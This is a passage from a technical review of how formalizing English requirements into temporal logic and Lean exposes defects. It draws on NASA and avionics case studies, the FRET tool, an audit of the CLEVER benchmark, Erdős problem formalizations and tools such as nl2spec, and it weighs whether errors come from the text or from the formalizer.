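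Part of the sentence lists four conditions in the form "A, B, C, or D": a backup for the bus controller is available (A), the controller changed in the last 20 seconds (B), the software is not allowed to reset a certain card (C), or it reset the card recently (D). Such a list normally means A ∨ B ∨ C ∨ D, so any one condition is enough. But the table in Easterbrook and colleagues' paper corresponds to A ∧ B ∧ (C ∨ D). If only A holds among the four, and the sentence's other conditions are met, the software must write off every device under the first formula but not under the second. Background documents didn't settle the questions about "and" and "or", so the experts needed the people who wrote the requirements to answer them.

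The next table lists the seven major findings from the two station studies, and the only logical error in the Cassini requirements.

| Defect | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| most procedures lack a duty to report their status before, during and after they run | studying a flowchart, before writing any logic |
| "and" and "or" leave the conditions unclear | restating sentences as truth tables |
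| no check for measurements that contradict each other | writing the formulas |
| unclear order of the general recovery steps | proving properties of the formulas |
| no test of a flag that forbids switching to the backup bus | automated check for overlapping conditions |
| missing conditions on the order of the bus recovery steps | automated check for overlapping conditions |
| timing conditions that can never be true | automated exploration of the model's behaviour |
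| a request can wait forever behind more urgent ones (Cassini) | close reading, then a failed proof |

The impossible timing conditions are the strongest case for using the tools. Several rules apply only if the software tried a certain recovery action "in the previous processing frame", meaning one cycle earlier. But after each action the software waits for it to take effect, and it acts again only after errors in two consecutive frames. By then the last action is always more than one frame in the past, so the condition is never true. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and the error appears only when someone works through several cycles.

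Easterbrook and colleagues think the problems that property checking revealed were unlikely to have been discovered at this stage without formal methods. That is plausible for the timing conditions, but not for the missing conditions on the order of the bus steps. A separate verification team had already noticed that problem informally, and it had been fixed by the time the formal check revealed it.

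The 37 Cassini issues were 11 unstated assumptions, 10 gaps in boundary cases or unlikely situations, 9 inconsistencies or traceability problems, 6 imprecise terms and the logical error. Few of them came from poor wording in the narrow sense. All 11 assumptions were correct, so a developer who shared them could have built the right system from the incomplete text, but a developer on the other side of an interface might not have shared them. Spacecraft engineers had to judge which of the unlikely situations were credible.

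The people who wrote the requirements reviewed the issues and decided which ones justified a change. Some issues were the experts' own misunderstandings, but Easterbrook and colleagues don't say how many.

### 281 "shall" statements

In *Proving the Shalls* (2006), Miller, Tribble and colleagues from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and NASA studied a flight guidance system. The system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and generates steering commands. The team wrote 281 requirements as English "shall" statements, built a 160-page executable model of the part that selects the guidance mode, and translated every statement by hand into a formula about the model. They then checked the formulas with a model checker, a program that explores all the states a model can reach and returns a counterexample if a formula fails.

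Most translations took a few minutes, but building the model took several weeks. The team designed the system to be typical in size and complexity, but it was not a real product. They report finding "numerous" errors in the requirements and the model but don't give a count.

One requirement was that pressing the HDG switch selects Heading Select mode if that mode is not already selected. With h for "Heading Select is selected" and s for "the switch is pressed", the team's usual pattern for such rules, in LTL notation, gives

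G((¬h ∧ ¬s) → X(s → h))

The model violated this in two ways. The system has two identical sides, and the inactive side ignores the switch. Another event can also arrive at the same moment and take priority. The team added both exceptions to the requirement, which in effect gives

G((¬h ∧ ¬s) → X((s ∧ active ∧ ¬outranked) → h))

Miller and colleagues concede that engineers already understood the first exception, that the side has to be active, and that writing it down probably had minimal value. The second exception belongs to a class of errors in which simultaneous inputs occasionally put the model into an unsafe state. Even if each of the 21 relevant inputs can only change or stay the same, there are over two million combinations in a single step. The team ranked the events by priority, had engineers review the ranking, and checked the safety properties again.

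Whether formalization reveals this gap depends on the formal language. Miller and colleagues chose a setting that let all the inputs change in one step. SCR, the notation in the bus study, assumes that only one input changes at a time, so formalizing the same English sentence in SCR would have raised no question about priority. The programmers would then have had to queue or discard events to make the assumption true.

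The repaired requirement also describes what the model does, so the repair shows that the text and the model disagreed, but not that the text was wrong. Whether the text was wrong is harder to judge because the team wrote both. The abstract of an earlier conference paper with the same title (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) mentions errors only in the model, while the later abstract adds errors in the requirements. The difference may only be one of emphasis, since both papers describe correcting the English statements, some of which were "just wrong".

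The team also used a theorem prover to look for situations in which the system ignores the pilot's input. They tried to prove that the flight director switch, which turns guidance cues on the pilot's display on and off, always has an effect. The proof failed because the system ignores the switch if the aircraft is flying too fast and the cues are on. After they added this exception, the proof took under ten seconds. But a prover can't determine whether ignoring the switch is a defect, because that depends on what a pilot should see while flying too fast.

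### The engine controller

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is NASA's software for writing requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH. Each requirement names a component and a response, and may also specify an operating mode, a condition and a timing. FRET translates the requirement into temporal logic and draws a diagram of when it applies. The timing options include "immediately" and "at the next timepoint", so a writer who formalizes the brake requirement has to choose between the same-state and next-state readings. But if the writer leaves the timing out, FRET defaults to "eventually".

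Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2021), in *FRETting about Requirements*, used the tool on a controller for a civilian aircraft engine. Their industrial partner, an aerospace research centre, supplied 14 requirements and 20 test cases. The first requirement says that control objectives must be satisfied under sensor faults while the controller tracks pilot commands. The researchers initially translated it as

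if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)

This has exact semantics, but the three phrases have simply become three Booleans, variables that are true or false. Nothing in the formula determines when "sensorfaults" is true. The researchers recognized this as a gap and filled it, along with many others, in hour-long monthly meetings with the partner over ten months. The result was 28 more detailed requirements, which provided several missing pieces:

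- A sensor fault means that a sensor's value is too far from its nominal value or is missing altogether.
- Tracking pilot commands means that the thrust moves from one value to another after the pilot changes the input.
- The control objectives are settling time, overshoot and steady-state error. The original text had introduced these with "e.g.", but the list turned out to be complete.
- The duty begins when the reference and observed sensor values differ by more than a limit E, and lasts until the difference falls below a second limit e. The original requirements had overlooked this start-and-stop condition.

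Farrell and colleagues conclude that an ambiguous phrase can have "a very precise meaning that was lost while drafting the requirements". This supports the lost-intention view, especially for sensor faults, which the partner had described in test cases before anyone asked about them. The evidence is weaker for the start-and-stop condition because its details came out of the discussions, where the partner may have remembered them or worked them out on the spot.

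The partner also checked the 28 requirements for errors and omissions. Yet one test case describes a sensor whose value deviates from nominal by *at most* R per cent, whereas the formula applies if the value is *more* than R above or below nominal. A sensor that is off by half of R fits the test case but not the formula. The partner may have explained in a meeting that R marks the point where a fault begins, but Farrell and colleagues don't discuss the difference. They do say that they misunderstood some of the text at first, and that much of the detail came from conversation rather than existing documents.

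### Four projects with FRET

A later review, *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025), compares the engine controller with three other systems that members of the group formalized. The last column of the table gives the number of requirements whose timing is "eventually", explicitly or by default.

| System | Source of the requirements | Written in FRETISH | Timing is "eventually" |
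|---|---|---|---|
| engine controller | industrial partner, then meetings and test cases | 42 of 42 | 14 |
| lung ventilator | published case-study document | 121 of 142 | 22 |
| inspection rover | the researchers' own hazard analysis | 28 of 28 | 13 |
| robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages | the researchers, for a nearly finished system | 20 of 20 | 17 |

These figures describe the grammar of the requirements, not their defects. For two of the four systems, the researchers wrote the requirements themselves, so there was no independent source text to check for defects. The FRETISH version of the ventilator requirements leaves out 21 of them, but those 21 aren't necessarily defective. FRETISH has no way to write "for every sensor", for example, so some clear requirements can't be expressed in it.

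About a third of the 211 formalized requirements have no deadline. This can be right for a goal such as grasping a piece of debris, but it is too weak for a rule like the brake requirement. For the engine controller, all 14 original requirements were formalized with "eventually", which is exact but probably not what anyone wanted. All 28 detailed requirements have an "until" condition instead.

The review's direct evidence of requirements defects comes from the robot arm. The researchers turned its requirements into runtime monitors, programs that watch a running system and report violations, and used them in simulation and on real hardware. The monitors revealed bugs in the requirements, which the researchers corrected but did not list or count. Writing the requirements in FRETISH had not been enough to find these bugs, since the monitors ran after formalization.

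### Five explanations for the same success

We can be fairly confident that real requirements contain defects and that people who formalize them find some, but much less confident that they find them because of the formal logic. Habli and Rae (2014), in *Formalism of Requirements for Safety-Critical Software*, point out that safety standards rely on this causal claim although it is only a hypothesis. They list five possible reasons why formalization finds errors: the precision of the notation, the act of restating the requirements in any new form, the expertise of the people, their effort, and the automated tools.

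The case studies provide some support for all five. In the first station study, Easterbrook and colleagues found that restructuring the flowchart, which they did before writing any logic, was the most cost-effective step. They also credit their experts' ignorance of the project. Because the experts didn't share the authors' assumptions, they questioned everything, though the need to write explicit formulas also prompted them to ask. An outsider who wrote no formulas would have had part of the same advantage. Effort must matter too, since few reviewers get a year to study 85 pages or ten months of meetings to discuss 14 sentences.

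The engine controller gives some support to the case for precision, since the partner said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the requirements. But the unexplained Boolean for sensor faults shows the limits of that precision. The case for automation is the strongest of the five, because the impossible timing conditions and the simultaneous inputs depend on combinations of events that people can't easily work through in their heads.

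Habli and Rae propose an experiment to separate the explanations. Participants would restate a set of requirements and report problems. The experimenters would vary how formal the new version is, how much it differs from the old one, the participants' expertise, the time available and the degree of automation. A factor would count as a cause if increasing it led people to find a larger number of distinct problems, independently of the other factors. A known supporter of each explanation would first have to agree that the test was fair. Habli and Rae report no results, and they say they don't yet know how large the groups or the tasks should be.

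None of the case studies above had a control team that spent the same time carefully reviewing the requirements in English. Their authors also favour formal methods. Easterbrook and colleagues say they ran their pilot studies partly to demonstrate that the methods are useful, and they call the work cost-effective without a detailed quantitative analysis of costs and benefits. Projects in which formalization found nothing are probably less likely to be published.

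Most controlled experiments on requirements review compare ways of reading. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) reports that they usually compare checklists with perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer adopts a role, such as tester. An experiment with 50 trained students found perspective-based reading more effective, and one with professional developers also favoured it over other inspection techniques. Since changing the reading technique alone can reveal more defects, a fair test of formalization would have to compare it with a good reading technique, not just with reviewers' usual practice.

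*Formal and Informal Specifications of a Secure System Component* (Fitzgerald, Brookes and colleagues, 1994) compares the two kinds of specification. But it covers only one component, and with so small a sample, any difference could come from the people involved as easily as from the notation.

The case studies also can't show that many formalization errors are really defects in the requirement. To estimate the share, we would need to count both the defects in the text and the formalizers' own mistakes in the same project. Easterbrook and colleagues and Farrell and colleagues mention their own misunderstandings but don't count them.

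### Defects reported by language models

Language models have begun to produce similar reports. In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 read cybersecurity requirements at the carmaker NIO sentence by sentence. The model extracts rules that can be checked against the code and lists contradictory, ambiguous or uncheckable statements separately. It reported 75 issues in 222 items.

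One password rule required uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but its example pattern broke the rule, and nobody noticed for more than a year. Another requirement said that a WiFi hotspot should switch off when the system is "not in use". The text seemed to mean that the whole system was idle, but the code switched the hotspot off after some local inactivity. Zhou and colleagues treat this mismatch as a defect in the requirement, not a coding bug.

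They call their figures preliminary. A manual check of the WiFi requirements found no incorrect rules, but they did not measure how many rules or defects the model missed. They also don't report how many of the 75 issues were accepted by the people who wrote the requirements. Because the rules are not formulas in a logic, the result supports one of Habli and Rae's rival explanations, namely that restating requirements in a checkable form finds defects with or without formal notation. A careful human reader could also have found the bad password example.

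*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* addresses the claim about formalization errors more directly. When its translator failed on proprietary aerospace requirements, the most common type of failure was ambiguity or missing context in the text. But the people who built the translator also classified its failures, and they had an incentive to blame the text.

Hall and Eiers use their tool VERIMED to look for requirements with multiple readings and for structural defects. An SMT solver checks whether any requirements contradict one another, are redundant, or have a trigger that can never occur. The bus requirements had this last kind of defect. However, VERIMED's formulas describe one moment at a time, so it would be hard to catch an error that depends on how long the software waits between actions.

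Language models would make part of Habli and Rae's experiment cheap to run. Researchers could give the same model the same requirements and number of calls under two conditions, asking for formulas in one and only for a list of unclear points in the other. The people who wrote the requirements could then judge the reported issues in shuffled order, without knowing which condition each came from. Expertise and effort would be nearly equal, so a difference in the number of real defects would be good evidence about the value of writing formulas, at least for that model. It would be weaker evidence about human engineers, who also learn from talking to the people who wrote the requirements.

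## Telling a defective requirement from a faulty translation

The weaker claim about defective requirements is that they cause some formalizations to fail, and that these failures look like ordinary mistranslations to anyone who sees only that two formulas differ. The stronger claim is that most formalization errors are of this kind. Engineers' reports rarely count the formalizers' own mistakes, so they can't show what share of wrong formulas comes from defective requirements.

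The weak form is easy to defend. The rotated-words task is one example, because its description doesn't settle what to do when the second word is empty. The strong form is a claim about proportions, so testing it requires a collection of errors for which someone has examined both the text and the formula. Two such collections from 2026 concern formulas written in Lean.

### An audit of 161 Lean specifications

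*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks adapted from HumanEval. Each task has an English description and a reference formula that CLEVER's creators wrote by hand. A model reads the description, writes its own formula, and must then prove that the two formulas are equivalent. CLEVER counts every failure against the model.

In the audit, the researchers investigated why the proofs failed. Three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempted all the tasks. An agent that couldn't prove two formulas equivalent could report that one of them contradicted the description or its test cases, or that both were valid interpretations. The researchers asked the agents to support these reports with rigorous arguments. They then merged the reports from Claude, the strongest of the three, into one verdict per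 task and inspected Claude's work by hand.

| Verdict | Tasks |
|---|---|
| the reference formula is wrong | 80 |
| a helper function supplied with the task is wrong | 1 |
| the formulas are equivalent | 65 |
| the formulas follow different but defensible readings | 13 |
| Claude produced no valid formula | 2 |

CLEVER's creators reviewed these findings and accepted all of them. Their acceptance is strong evidence about the 80 wrong references, since they were admitting their own mistakes, but weaker evidence about the 13 differences of reading, because the descriptions come from HumanEval and nobody asked the people who wrote them what they had meant. The results from the other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, mostly matched Claude's findings about the faults. Between them, they flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 faulty tasks and in only 8 of the other 80.

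Sosso and colleagues sort the faults in the 80 references into 12 types, which form four larger groups.

| Fault in the reference | Tasks | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| hazards of writing in Lean | 48 | 60% |
| over- or under-restrictive constraints | 10 | 12.5% |
| missing edge cases | 4 | 5% |
| wrong interpretation of the description | 21 | 26% |

The rows add up to 83 rather than 80 because three tasks (99, 130 and 139) appear in two rows each. Sosso and colleagues write that the hazards affect 48 tasks and that "the remaining 34" have errors of meaning, which would make 82 tasks. The correct split, based on their lists of task numbers, is 46 tasks with only hazards, 32 with only errors of meaning, and two with both.

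The most common hazard, in 15 tasks, is an "and" in place of an "if … then". Task 49 involves a remainder after division by p, which makes sense only if p is positive. The reference has the form p > 0 ∧ Q, where Q describes the right answer. This is false at p = 0 whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it. The form p > 0 → Q would place no limit on the program when p is 0. Another 12 tasks have missing parentheses. Lean reads P → Q ∧ R as P → (Q ∧ R), so someone who meant (P → Q) ∧ R loses the requirement R whenever P is false. These hazards are not all specific to Lean, since people can confuse "and" with "if … then" in any logic, but none of them comes from the English text.

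In most of the 21 tasks in the "wrong interpretation" group, the error looks like a plain mistake rather than a misreading of unclear text. One reference decrypts a message where the task is to encrypt it. Another selects the smallest prime number instead of the largest, and a third adds up the numbers in odd positions instead of even ones. The groups are also not clearly separated. The reference for task 103 rounds an average down instead of to the nearest whole number because of how Lean divides whole numbers, yet it is classed as a wrong interpretation, not a hazard.

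A proof of equivalence can also hide a fault. CLEVER's theorem has the form

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

Two formulas P and Q are equivalent when a program satisfies P on every input exactly when it satisfies Q on every input. If each formula has some input on which no program can satisfy it, then no program satisfies either formula on every input, and the equivalence holds trivially. Claude proved two such equivalences, for tasks 67 and 160.

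### How often the text was to blame

In CLEVER, 13 failures were due to the text and 80 to a wrong reference, so the text accounts for 14% of the two together. This probably understates how many descriptions are underspecified. A task counted as having a wrong reference if any of Claude's runs found an error there, even if its description was also ambiguous, and two formulas can agree on an ambiguous description because both follow the same reading. The text's share was higher in Claude's first run, but still less than a quarter. Excluding four timeouts, Claude failed to prove equivalence in 98 tasks in that run, and it attributed 22 of these failures to different readings and 76 to an error in one or both formulas.

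The other collection gives a similar result. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Its maintainers distinguish three levels of error:

- translation: the informal statement is accurate and explicit, and the formula gets it wrong;
- underspecified: the informal statement is accurate but lacks detail, such as a convention that excludes trivial cases;
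- source: the informal statement isn't what its author intended.

*Formal Conjectures* reports 291 corrected errors. The two most common types, which account for 48% and 35% of the total, are both translation errors, so at most 17% can come from the source text. According to the paper, though, an expert in Lean who doesn't know the mathematical field finds source errors the hardest to fix and translation errors the easiest, so a larger share of the source errors may remain uncorrected.

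The strong form is false as a claim about the errors in these two collections. The text accounts for only a small share of them, and even that share may overstate the number of defective texts, because a text that can be read in different ways isn't always defective. In CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues assigned 142 labels to the differences they found across all of Claude's runs, and 73 of these labels concern inputs at the edge of the range, such as what a program should do with a negative length. The gap in the description is harmless if nobody will ever give the program such an input.

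These gaps also make it hard to match the reading that a reference follows. The researchers asked Claude to write a formula for every admissible reading of 105 tasks, up to four per task. Of the 290 formulas it produced, 15 were equivalent to the reference, and they covered only 11 tasks, partly because many of the references were wrong. Each gap also multiplies the number of readings. A description with three independent gaps, with two options each, has eight readings, and four formulas can cover only half of them.

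### Assigning the fault in a single case

Proportions don't tell an engineer what went wrong with a particular formula. Four questions help:

1. Does the text rule the formula out? The text includes any definitions and examples that come with it. If it does, the translation is faulty.
2. If the text doesn't rule it out, do competent readers divide over the behaviour in question? If they do, the requirement is ambiguous or vague. If they all reject the formula, they share an assumption that the text omits.
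3. Does rewriting the text remove the error, including for formalizers who had no part in the rewriting? If so, the text probably contributed.
4. Does a better formalizer avoid the error with the same text? If so, the text was probably good enough.

Reading the text and consulting readers are the direct tests. Rewriting the text and changing the formalizer are experiments, useful mainly when too few competent readers are available.

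Task 27 in CLEVER requires a program to turn small letters into capitals and capitals into small letters. The reference formula requires only that each letter of the output have the opposite case to the letter in the same position of the input, so a program that turned "Hello" into "qWXYZ" would satisfy it. Sosso and colleagues call this an uncommon but defensible reading in one place and list it among the 80 faults in another. The second classification is correct. The translation is faulty because changing the case of a letter leaves it the same letter, and no competent reader would accept "qWXYZ".

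Task 57 is to decide whether a list of numbers is monotonic. One formula accepts [1, 1, 2] as increasing and another doesn't. Some mathematicians use "increasing" for lists that may stay level and others only for lists that always rise, so competent readers disagree. The agents disagreed too. Claude judged both formulas defensible, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi each judged the reference to be at fault at least once. The requirement is ambiguous, so a formalizer who picks either reading has made no mistake, although it would help to mention the choice.

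A harder case is task 124, which asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy. Sosso and colleagues point out that the description leaves open whether single-digit months and days are acceptable. Many programmers will reject 3-7-2026 because "mm" conventionally stands for two digits, while others will think the format specifies only the order of month, day and year. If nearly every reader rejected 3-7-2026, a formula that accepted it would be a faulty translation for those readers, even though the rule is unstated. If readers were divided, the requirement would be ambiguous. Without a survey, I would call the requirement defective, since adding "two digits each" would have made it clear. The task doesn't appear in the audit's lists of faults and mismatches, perhaps because the reference and a generated formula happened to be based on the same reading.

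Task 32 is missing an assumption. A program must find a point where a polynomial is zero, and the benchmark requires the answer to be a rational number. But the only real root of x³ + 2 is irrational, so no program can return it exactly. The reference therefore accepts an approximate answer within a fixed tolerance, while the formulas the agents wrote required an exact one. Neither the description nor its examples mention a tolerance. A skilled formalizer could work out that some tolerance is necessary but not its value, so the defect is in the requirement and can be fixed only by specifying that value.

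Sometimes the four questions aren't enough to tell which is at fault, and only the author can say. Task 30, for example, is to pick out certain numbers from a list. The reference accepts the right numbers in any order, while Claude's formula requires their original order. If the author left order out deliberately, to allow any order, Claude's formula is too strict, but if the author assumed the original order without stating it, the reference is too weak.

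### Rewriting the text

SpecFix, a tool by Jia and colleagues that rewrites task descriptions, makes it possible to try the rewriting test on many tasks at once. Across three models and two benchmarks, it changed about 24% of the descriptions. On those tasks, they found that the share of programs passing the hidden tests rose by a relative 33.7% on average when the same model rewrote the description and wrote the programs. When a different model wrote the programs, the share rose by 9.6%, and it fell in three of the 12 combinations.

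If the fault had been entirely in the text, a repair should have helped every model about equally. The gap suggests that much of the gain came from fitting the wording to one model. SpecFix itself causes some of the gap, because it keeps a rewritten text only if the text improves the results of the model that rewrote it. The 9.6% is therefore the better guide to how much was wrong with the texts.

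Even a repair that helps every model doesn't prove that the text was defective. One description defines the answer as the biggest even number in the range from x to y inclusive, or −1 if there is none. SpecFix added that the answer is −1 if x is greater than y, and Jia and colleagues count this as a successful repair of an implicit edge case. But a range from 13 to 12 contains no numbers, so the original text already implied −1, and one of its examples showed this result. The addition only states a consequence that a careless reader might miss.

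In another of their tasks, the requirement is defective and the translation is faulty. The description asks for the surface area of a pyramid given its "height", without specifying whether this is the vertical height or the slant height, measured along a sloping face. A worked example fits only the slant height. DeepSeek-V3's programs all failed this example, but once SpecFix had put "slant height" into the text, every program was correct. The wording was ambiguous, so the requirement needed repair. But the requirement included the example, which ruled out the vertical height, so the model's translation was faulty too.

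Models also do not reliably identify which texts need repair. Every model in Dai and colleagues' analysis flagged the same 20 tasks, but in Jia and colleagues' experiments on the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, SpecFix rewrote 33 descriptions with DeepSeek-V3, 34 with Qwen2.5-Coder and 65 with GPT-4o. The models differed even more when the researchers simply asked them to find and resolve ambiguities. Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote 15% of the descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 34% and GPT-4o 63%, and all three wrote fewer correct programs afterwards. A text that several models flag independently is worth rechecking, but one model's flag is weak evidence that competent people would disagree about its meaning.

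### Whether better formalizers make the errors disappear

If a text doesn't settle a question, no amount of skill will extract the answer from it. So under the strong claim, most errors should persist as models improve, while slips in logic should become rarer. This prediction isn't exact, because a better model may also be better at guessing what authors usually mean, or may have seen the benchmark in training. An error's disappearance is therefore only partial evidence that the text was sound.

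Liu and colleagues compared five models on 96 of their tasks for Java classes. Each model wrote five formulas per task.

| Model | First formula correct | Tasks wrong at first | Tasks wrong in all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 24 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.0% | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-oss | 77.1% | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.5% | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.6% | 9 | 7 |

Claude got only nine tasks wrong at first, so it found the right formula from the same text on at least 15 of the 24 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder got wrong. This contradicts the strong claim as applied to the weaker model, unless Claude was guessing unusually well.

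Claude's own errors look different. If Claude had picked between two readings with equal probability, four more attempts would have produced the right formula for nearly all of the nine tasks, but they did so for only two. Claude may have consistently chosen a reading that the reference doesn't use, the text may have lost a detail, or the reference may be wrong. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the models failed on the same few tasks in all five attempts, which would be useful to know.

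The larger problem is that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote these descriptions from the reference formulas, so they are likely to include cases from the formulas that someone writing a real requirement may never have thought about. The comparison can show that many errors on fairly complete texts are the formalizer's fault, but it can't show how many industrial requirements are defective.

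A smaller set of 39 tasks, with descriptions written by one of the researchers, hints at the difference. GPT-oss got 74.4% of them right at the first attempt, compared with 85.3% of the 416 tasks in the main set, which has machine-written descriptions. Qwen2.5-Coder got 64.1%, compared with 75.0%. But the 39 tasks involve other Java classes, which may be harder, and the researcher also worked from the formulas.

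Another set shows how a formalizer can go wrong even when the intended meaning is fixed. Liu and colleagues changed 66 correct assertions into incorrect or misleading ones and had Sonnet describe them in English, so a faithful translation should be false of the code. GPT-oss translated 54.5% correctly on the first attempt and Qwen2.5-Coder 16.7%. The researchers suspect that the models were biased towards assertions that look valid and so wrote what the code ought to do instead of what the description said.

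CLEVER offers a better test of the strong claim, because the descriptions existed before anyone wrote the Lean formulas. On the 80 tasks where the audit found no fault in the reference or its helper functions, the three agents had these results when they received extra guidance, examples and test cases:

| Agent | Equivalent to the reference | Judged valid, but not equivalent | No valid formula, or no verdict |
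|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 16 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 20 | 4 |

The number in the last column falls from 23 to 4 as the agents get stronger, but the number in the middle column doesn't. The guidance had a similar effect on Claude across all 161 tasks. The errors Claude found in its own formulas fell from 10 to 2, while the differences in interpretation rose from 22 to 31. This is the pattern to expect if skill removes translation mistakes but not gaps in the requirements.

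The strong claim is wrong about most formalizers so far, but it may become right about the best ones. When the reference is sound and the formalizer rarely makes mistakes, most of the remaining mismatches are differences in how the requirement is read. The main reason for caution is that each agent judged its own formulas, and a lenient agent would report a difference of reading where a stricter judge would find a mistake. All three agents reported a difference of reading for only 8 of the 13 tasks that the audit classified that way.

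### Faults in the source of a mathematical problem

A formula can match its text exactly and still miss what the author meant. The clearest candidates for this kind of mismatch come from the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, because people have begun to formalize them and AI systems have begun to solve them.

Erdős problem 978 concerns a polynomial f of degree k. The original question was whether f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime's (k−2)th power divides it. Mathematicians refined the question after several attempts at formalization. According to *Formal Conjectures*, it now requires that k is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime has a (k−2)th power dividing every value of f. Two of these conditions are easy to justify. If k is 3, no prime may divide f(n), so f(n) must be 1 or −1, which can happen for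 only finitely many n. If the (k−2)th power of some prime divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no. Erdős surely didn't mean to ask about either case, so his original wording was defective, and a literal translation would have been faithful to it.

Erdős problem 124 is a less certain case. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of it in Lean within hours. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) includes an assessment by Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems. Bloom confirmed that the Lean statement correctly formalizes a problem that Erdős asked in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one, which Aristotle solved, appeared in two 1997 problem collections.

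It is unclear whether Erdős meant to ask the easier question. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Bloom is more cautious. He thinks Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but calls this "pure speculation". He also mentions some weak evidence that Erdős didn't miswrite it. The 1996 paper doesn't note the easy solution, so its authors may have overlooked it, in which case Erdős may have meant the question as written.

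The case also involved an ordinary translation error. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement at first contained a hypothesis the formalizers hadn't intended, though Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it. Comparing the formula with the published text is enough to find that error, but not to determine whether the text says what Erdős meant. He died in 1996, so that question may stay open.

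## Asking the author which reading was meant

Erdős can no longer say which version of problem 124 he meant, but most requirements have authors who can still answer questions. Several tools now have a language model propose formulas and leave the final choice to a person. Depending on the tool, that person sees pieces of a formula, English sentences or concrete behaviours. The choice of format matters because someone who misunderstands the question can give a wrong answer, and the tool will still record it as the author's intention.

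### Phrases linked to pieces of a formula

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) links each part of an LTL formula to the phrase it came from. The user types a sentence, and a language model returns a formula with a list of these links. The tool runs the model several times, scores each link by how many runs produced it, and offers alternatives in a menu. The user can add, change or delete links, and the model then writes a new formula that takes the user's links as given. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model first writes G(a ∧ b), which requires both to hold all the time. When the user changes the link for "b holds as well" to "→ b", the model produces the right formula, G(a → b).

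To test the tool, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected a model to find difficult, along with the formulas they intended. The model Codex got 16 right at the first attempt, and up to three rounds of editing links fixed another 15. With GPT-3.5, editing raised the total from 12 to 21. The researchers apparently did the editing themselves and could compare each result with the expert's formula, so the experiment shows that editing links is a good way to correct a known error, but not that an ordinary user would notice the error.

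Some errors are hard to notice in this format. One example requires that, globally, two grants "do not hold at the same time until it is allowed". The tool translates this as G(¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) U a), which Cosler and colleagues call correct. But that formula is equivalent to

G(¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) ∨ a) ∧ GFa

The second half requires permission, a, to be given repeatedly for as long as the system runs. If permission comes once and never returns, the formula forbids that behaviour, although many readers would think the restriction had ended. The link between "do not hold at the same time" and ¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) is correct. The extra requirement comes from the way G and U combine, so no single link shows it.

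Another sentence in the test is "whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert's formula was G(a → (b ∨ Xb)), and the tool's was G(a → XXb). The expert's formula allows a and b to hold together in one state and never again, so b holds in neither of the next two steps. The expert may have counted the current state as a step or made a mistake. The test can't distinguish these because it treats the expert's formula as the intended meaning.

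Editing can also waste the user's time. Cosler and colleagues' main example of ambiguity is "a holds until b holds or always a holds", where the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ Ga and the tool wrote a U (b ∨ Ga). These formulas are equivalent, since both are true exactly when a holds until b does or a holds forever. An automatic equivalence check would have shown that the correction was unnecessary.

### Why people misread formulas

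Greenman and colleagues began studying LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, many of whom knew some LTL, noticed it. In the surveys that followed, people made errors when translating formulas into English, translating English into formulas, and judging whether a formula was true of a given behaviour. Translating English into LTL, which the author of a specification has to do, was the most common source of errors.

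A reader who takes U in its weak sense, as half of one group of students did, would approve the formula about grants because the weak sense drops the requirement that permission keep returning. Asking for confirmation doesn't help here, since the reader sincerely confirms a formula that doesn't mean what they think it means.

Greenman and colleagues distinguish a misconception, which is a wrong idea about the logic, from a mistake, which may come from tiredness or a slip of the hand. In their last round, they asked 11 students to explain their reasoning aloud to tell the two apart. A tool that records only "accept" or "reject" can't distinguish a misconception from a mistake.

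### Candidates restated in English

An author who can't read LTL can still check a plain-language description of each formula. Kang and colleagues, who use the brake requirement as their example, translate the candidate formulas back into plain sentences and let the developer choose several of them or none. The option to choose none is useful because it lets the developer report that every candidate is wrong. Choosing several is harder to interpret. The developer may mean that either behaviour is acceptable, in which case the formulas should be joined with "or", or that both rules apply, in which case they should be joined with "and". The developer may also see no difference between the sentences, in which case the question needs to be clearer.

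The description may also be ambiguous. "When the pilot brakes, the autopilot switches off" naturally describes both the same-state and the next-state formula, so an author could approve it without choosing between them.

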